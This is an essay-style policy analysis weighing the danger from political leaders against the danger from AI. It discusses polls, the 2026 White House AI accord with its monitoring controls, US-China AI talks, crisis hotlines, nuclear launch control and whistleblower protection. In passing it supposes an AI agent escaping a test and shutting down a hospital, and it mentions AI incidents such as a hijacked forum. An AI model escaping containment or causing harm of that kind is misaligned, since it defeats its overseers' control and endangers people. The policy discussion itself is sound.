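Some critics think warnings of an AI catastrophe draw attention away from harm that is already happening. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. The editors meant the present harms of AI. Someone who is more afraid of bad leaders can adapt their argument:

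1. The public and officials can attend to only a few dangers at once.
2. Warnings about future AI take up some of that attention.
3. Without the warnings, more attention would go to failures of government, such as weak checks on a president's nuclear orders.
4. Attention would do more good there.

The third premise is the weakest, because a person who stops reading about superintelligence may read about football instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises similar doubts about the original argument. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the warnings and the rush of investment in AI than the critics' claim that the warnings caused the investment. The paper does accept that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

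Some evidence also goes against the second premise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, concluded that warnings of extinction had not led to sustained public campaigning. People became more concerned when messages were about lost jobs, relationships or mental health. The study came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed how people respond.

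The opposite complaint is that daily politics crowds out AI. Research on disaster relief shows that crowding out can happen. A 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide, by the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, that had nothing to do with how much help the victims needed.

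Wiblin judges in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important issue in the November 2026 American elections, although he thinks AI policy is far from what voters want. The Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that Congress felt more urgency about AI after hearings in early December on spying allegations involving the head of the chip company Nvidia.

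### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the original argument on 10,800 people in three online surveys between February and June 2024. Respondents in the first and third surveys were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. In each survey, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another group read about present harms such as biased decisions, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

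Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the average effect of the catastrophe headlines.

| What participants rated | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | No figure | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | No figure | +0.12 |
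| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | No figure | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | No figure | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, three or four would still seem true (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). They therefore adjusted their results for the number of tests. Afterward, only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 remained statistically significant.

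Only the drop of 0.42 favours the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. The third survey, which was larger, found no such drop. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe.

These experiments compare future harms from AI with present ones, so they do not show whether fear of AI makes people care less about bad leaders. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to that question by asking participants how important they found other social issues, but their main text does not report the results. People can also express high concern about every risk on a rating scale, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the findings count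 against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

A better test of the argument about leaders would be to show people the same headlines and then ask them to divide a fixed budget between AI safety and, say, checks on orders to use nuclear weapons.

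### The Doomsday Clock

Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, and it has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Midnight on the clock represents a global catastrophe caused by humans. Each year a board of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies consults a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, then decides how close to midnight to set the hands.

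On January 27, 2026, the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board blamed a "failure of leadership" for the dangers from nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI alike. It criticised the leaders of the United States, Russia and China for preferring grandiosity and competition to diplomacy, but credited Trump with trying in early 2025 to end the war in Ukraine and with suggesting that the major powers disarm.

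The board calls the spread of autocracy a "threat accelerant" that makes the other dangers harder to reverse, but does not consider it an existential threat in itself. This is close to what Toby Ord means by a risk factor. The board therefore supports the claim that leaders are a cause of the danger from AI, though it does not say that they are more dangerous than AI.

The Clock cannot settle that question, because it measures the board's opinion of the overall situation. No formula turns treaties or warheads into seconds, and moving from 89 seconds to 85 does not mean the risk rose by 4 or 5 percent. The hands also move too rarely to follow a crisis. They stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, and their next move, in 1963, was backward. The Clock's defenders can fairly reply that it is meant to track lasting trends and attract attention.

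The Bulletin also says its work rests on the belief that "because humans created them, we can control them". This is reasonable for warheads, but people who fear loss of control doubt that it will be true of superintelligence. The board's main complaints about AI are that armies are adopting it too quickly, that it could help design pathogens, and that it spreads falsehoods. All three involve people using the technology badly, so it is natural for the board to blame leaders.

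### The World Economic Forum's rankings

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 risks separately by severity. The forum, which holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders at Davos, asked more than 1,300 experts to rate each risk from 1 to 7 over the next two years and over the next ten.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and similar measures) | 1 | 19 |
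| Armed conflict between states | 5 | 12 |
| Erosion of human rights or civic freedoms | 8 | 16 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

AI rises further than any other risk between the two lists. The forum thinks respondents either saw AI's dangers as distant or counted them under more immediate risks such as war. Leaders decide on wars and sanctions, so the pattern fits the view that they are the greater danger in the near term and AI the greater danger later.

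But this is weak evidence for that view. "Bad leadership" was not on the list, and leaders are not the only cause of every war. The experts answered before the AI incidents of 2026, and "adverse outcomes of AI" can mean lost jobs as well as extinction. The low rank for nuclear weapons also suggests that many respondents did not rate severity alone. Few things would be more severe than a nuclear war, so they probably ranked it low because they thought it unlikely. Respondents under 30 were more worried about nuclear weapons, ranking them tenth over the next ten years.

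### What polls show

Polls that ask only about AI show broad unease. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Wiblin cites another poll in which 67 percent said it was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if the rules slow development.

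An April 2023 YouGov poll allows a rough comparison. YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that various things would end the human race. About two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and a similar share about a world war, compared with 46 percent for AI. ChatGPT had been released only months earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

In Chapman University's 2024 survey of American fears, 65 percent of respondents were afraid or very afraid of corrupt government officials, a larger share than for any other fear on a long list, and 55 percent feared that their country would be drawn into another world war. But corruption is different from poor judgement, and a corrupt official may be no threat to humanity. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to say they were afraid. Voters would reveal more about their priorities if they had to choose between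 a candidate who would restrain AI and one who would avoid wars.

### The White House accord

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced AI models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On September 29, two weeks after calling a smart president the only guardrail AI needs, he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

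Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

These controls could have helped with the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI took days to notice. But Trump called the accord "morally binding" because no law enforces it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor. The accord also covers only what companies' models do, so none of the four layers would necessarily stop a president who ordered an obedient model to spy on his opponents.

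The companies later agreed, at a White House meeting on December 3, to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31. It is too early to say whether the accord has changed how any company behaves.

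### The case for few limits and the calls for binding rules

Trump's administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), and the vice president praised this policy at the signing of an industry accord. Trump regards AI as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says people are already using in cyberattacks. Companies can also revise voluntary standards faster than Congress can amend a law, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

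The argument from competition is strongest against a long pause that only American companies would observe, and much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would take little time. By signing the accord, Trump and the companies have also accepted that outside audits are useful. They disagree with their critics mainly about whether anyone should be able to punish a company that skips an audit.

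Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, want binding rules but have not agreed on which ones. The Associated Press lists proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems. Some of the bills have Republican support. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all development of the most advanced AI and has modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

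Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, an override would still need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 House Republicans, by Wiblin's seat counts. Wiblin thinks that would be hard for a strong bill but possible for modest measures. Congress could also attach rules to a bill the president cannot easily refuse, such as one that funds the government.

### Talks between the United States and China

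Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover AI agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

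Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency gave a more general account, saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to have the central role.

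These talks show that leaders who compete over AI can still see a shared danger in it, but they depend heavily on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump must leave office in January 2029, and nothing yet obliges his successor to continue the talks.

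### Crisis hotlines

Some measures would reduce the dangers from both leaders and AI. A hotline, for example, lets leaders check what has happened before they retaliate. In 1962 messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the next year their governments set up a direct line. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, so that the Soviets would not mistake the flight for an attack.

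The new US-China channel could help keep leaders from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, US officials could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident. Xi Jinping would then have less reason to treat it as an act of war. Chinese engineers would also learn what to block, which would reduce the danger from the agent itself.

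The analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Most American proposals for compulsory reporting are still bills, so the US government might learn of an accident too late to warn anyone.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers and believes what it hears. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had attacked on purpose could use the hotline to claim that its AI had malfunctioned.

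### Human control over nuclear launch

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Keeping that promise would prevent one kind of AI catastrophe, in which a faulty or misaligned system launches missiles itself. It would do almost nothing to stop a reckless leader, because a president could order a strike alone without breaking the agreement.

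The promise could help reduce both dangers if governments added two rules. One would require officers to check any AI-generated warning against the original data before it reached the president, to reduce the danger from AI errors such as the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo. The other would reduce the danger from a leader's poor judgement by requiring a second person's consent to a launch or, as in Markey and Lieu's bill, Congress's consent to a first strike.

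Neither country can easily verify what software the other uses in its command centres. The Shenzhen agreement is also vague about what counts as a "major" operation and how much a person must do to be "involved". For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved even though they have hardly made the decision themselves.

### Protection for whistleblowers

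Secrecy makes both dangers worse. OpenAI's silence about the hijacked German wiki forum is one example. If employees can report such incidents to a regulator without losing their jobs, the government has a chance to act before a more capable model does the same thing. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support such protection for AI companies' staff.

Protecting officials who speak out could reduce the danger from leaders in a similar way. If a president justifies a war with a threat that analysts know is doubtful, a protected route to Congress lets them say so before the fighting starts. Engineers ordered to build secret loyalties into military AI could also use that route to expose the order, which depends on their silence.

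Whistleblowers can expose secrets that governments have good reasons to keep, and a resentful employee can make false accusations. Sending complaints to an inspector or a closed committee instead of the press avoids much of this harm, but the inspectors need protection too. In April 2020 Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who had told Congress about a complaint over Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Trump said he no longer had full confidence in Atkinson. The law would offer even less protection in an autocracy. No statute would have saved Peng Dehuai from Mao, because Mao controlled the people who would have enforced it.

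### Independent advice to leaders

Independent advisers can reduce the danger from leaders by giving them unwelcome information and alternatives that their staff have left out. They can also reduce the danger from AI by telling leaders whether companies' safety claims are true. A president may learn too late that a model is unsafe after hearing only from AI companies, or ban something harmless after hearing only from their opponents.

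Trump has created a body that could do part of this work. His Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in early February 2027. Wide consultation is a strength, but the force's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. The senior officials who will run it may find it hard to tell the president that this lead has become dangerous, because he can dismiss them.

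American presidents have had more independent advisers in the past. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, Dwight Eisenhower brought a committee of leading scientists into the White House, and they later helped him pursue a ban on nuclear tests. Some members publicly opposed Richard Nixon's plans for a supersonic airliner and for missile defence, and he abolished the committee in 1973. Nixon's defenders could say that advisers who campaign against a president's policies cannot expect his trust. Congress could set up a similar body by law, with fixed terms for its members and a duty to publish its main findings, so that a president who ignored its advice could not also keep those findings from Congress and the public.
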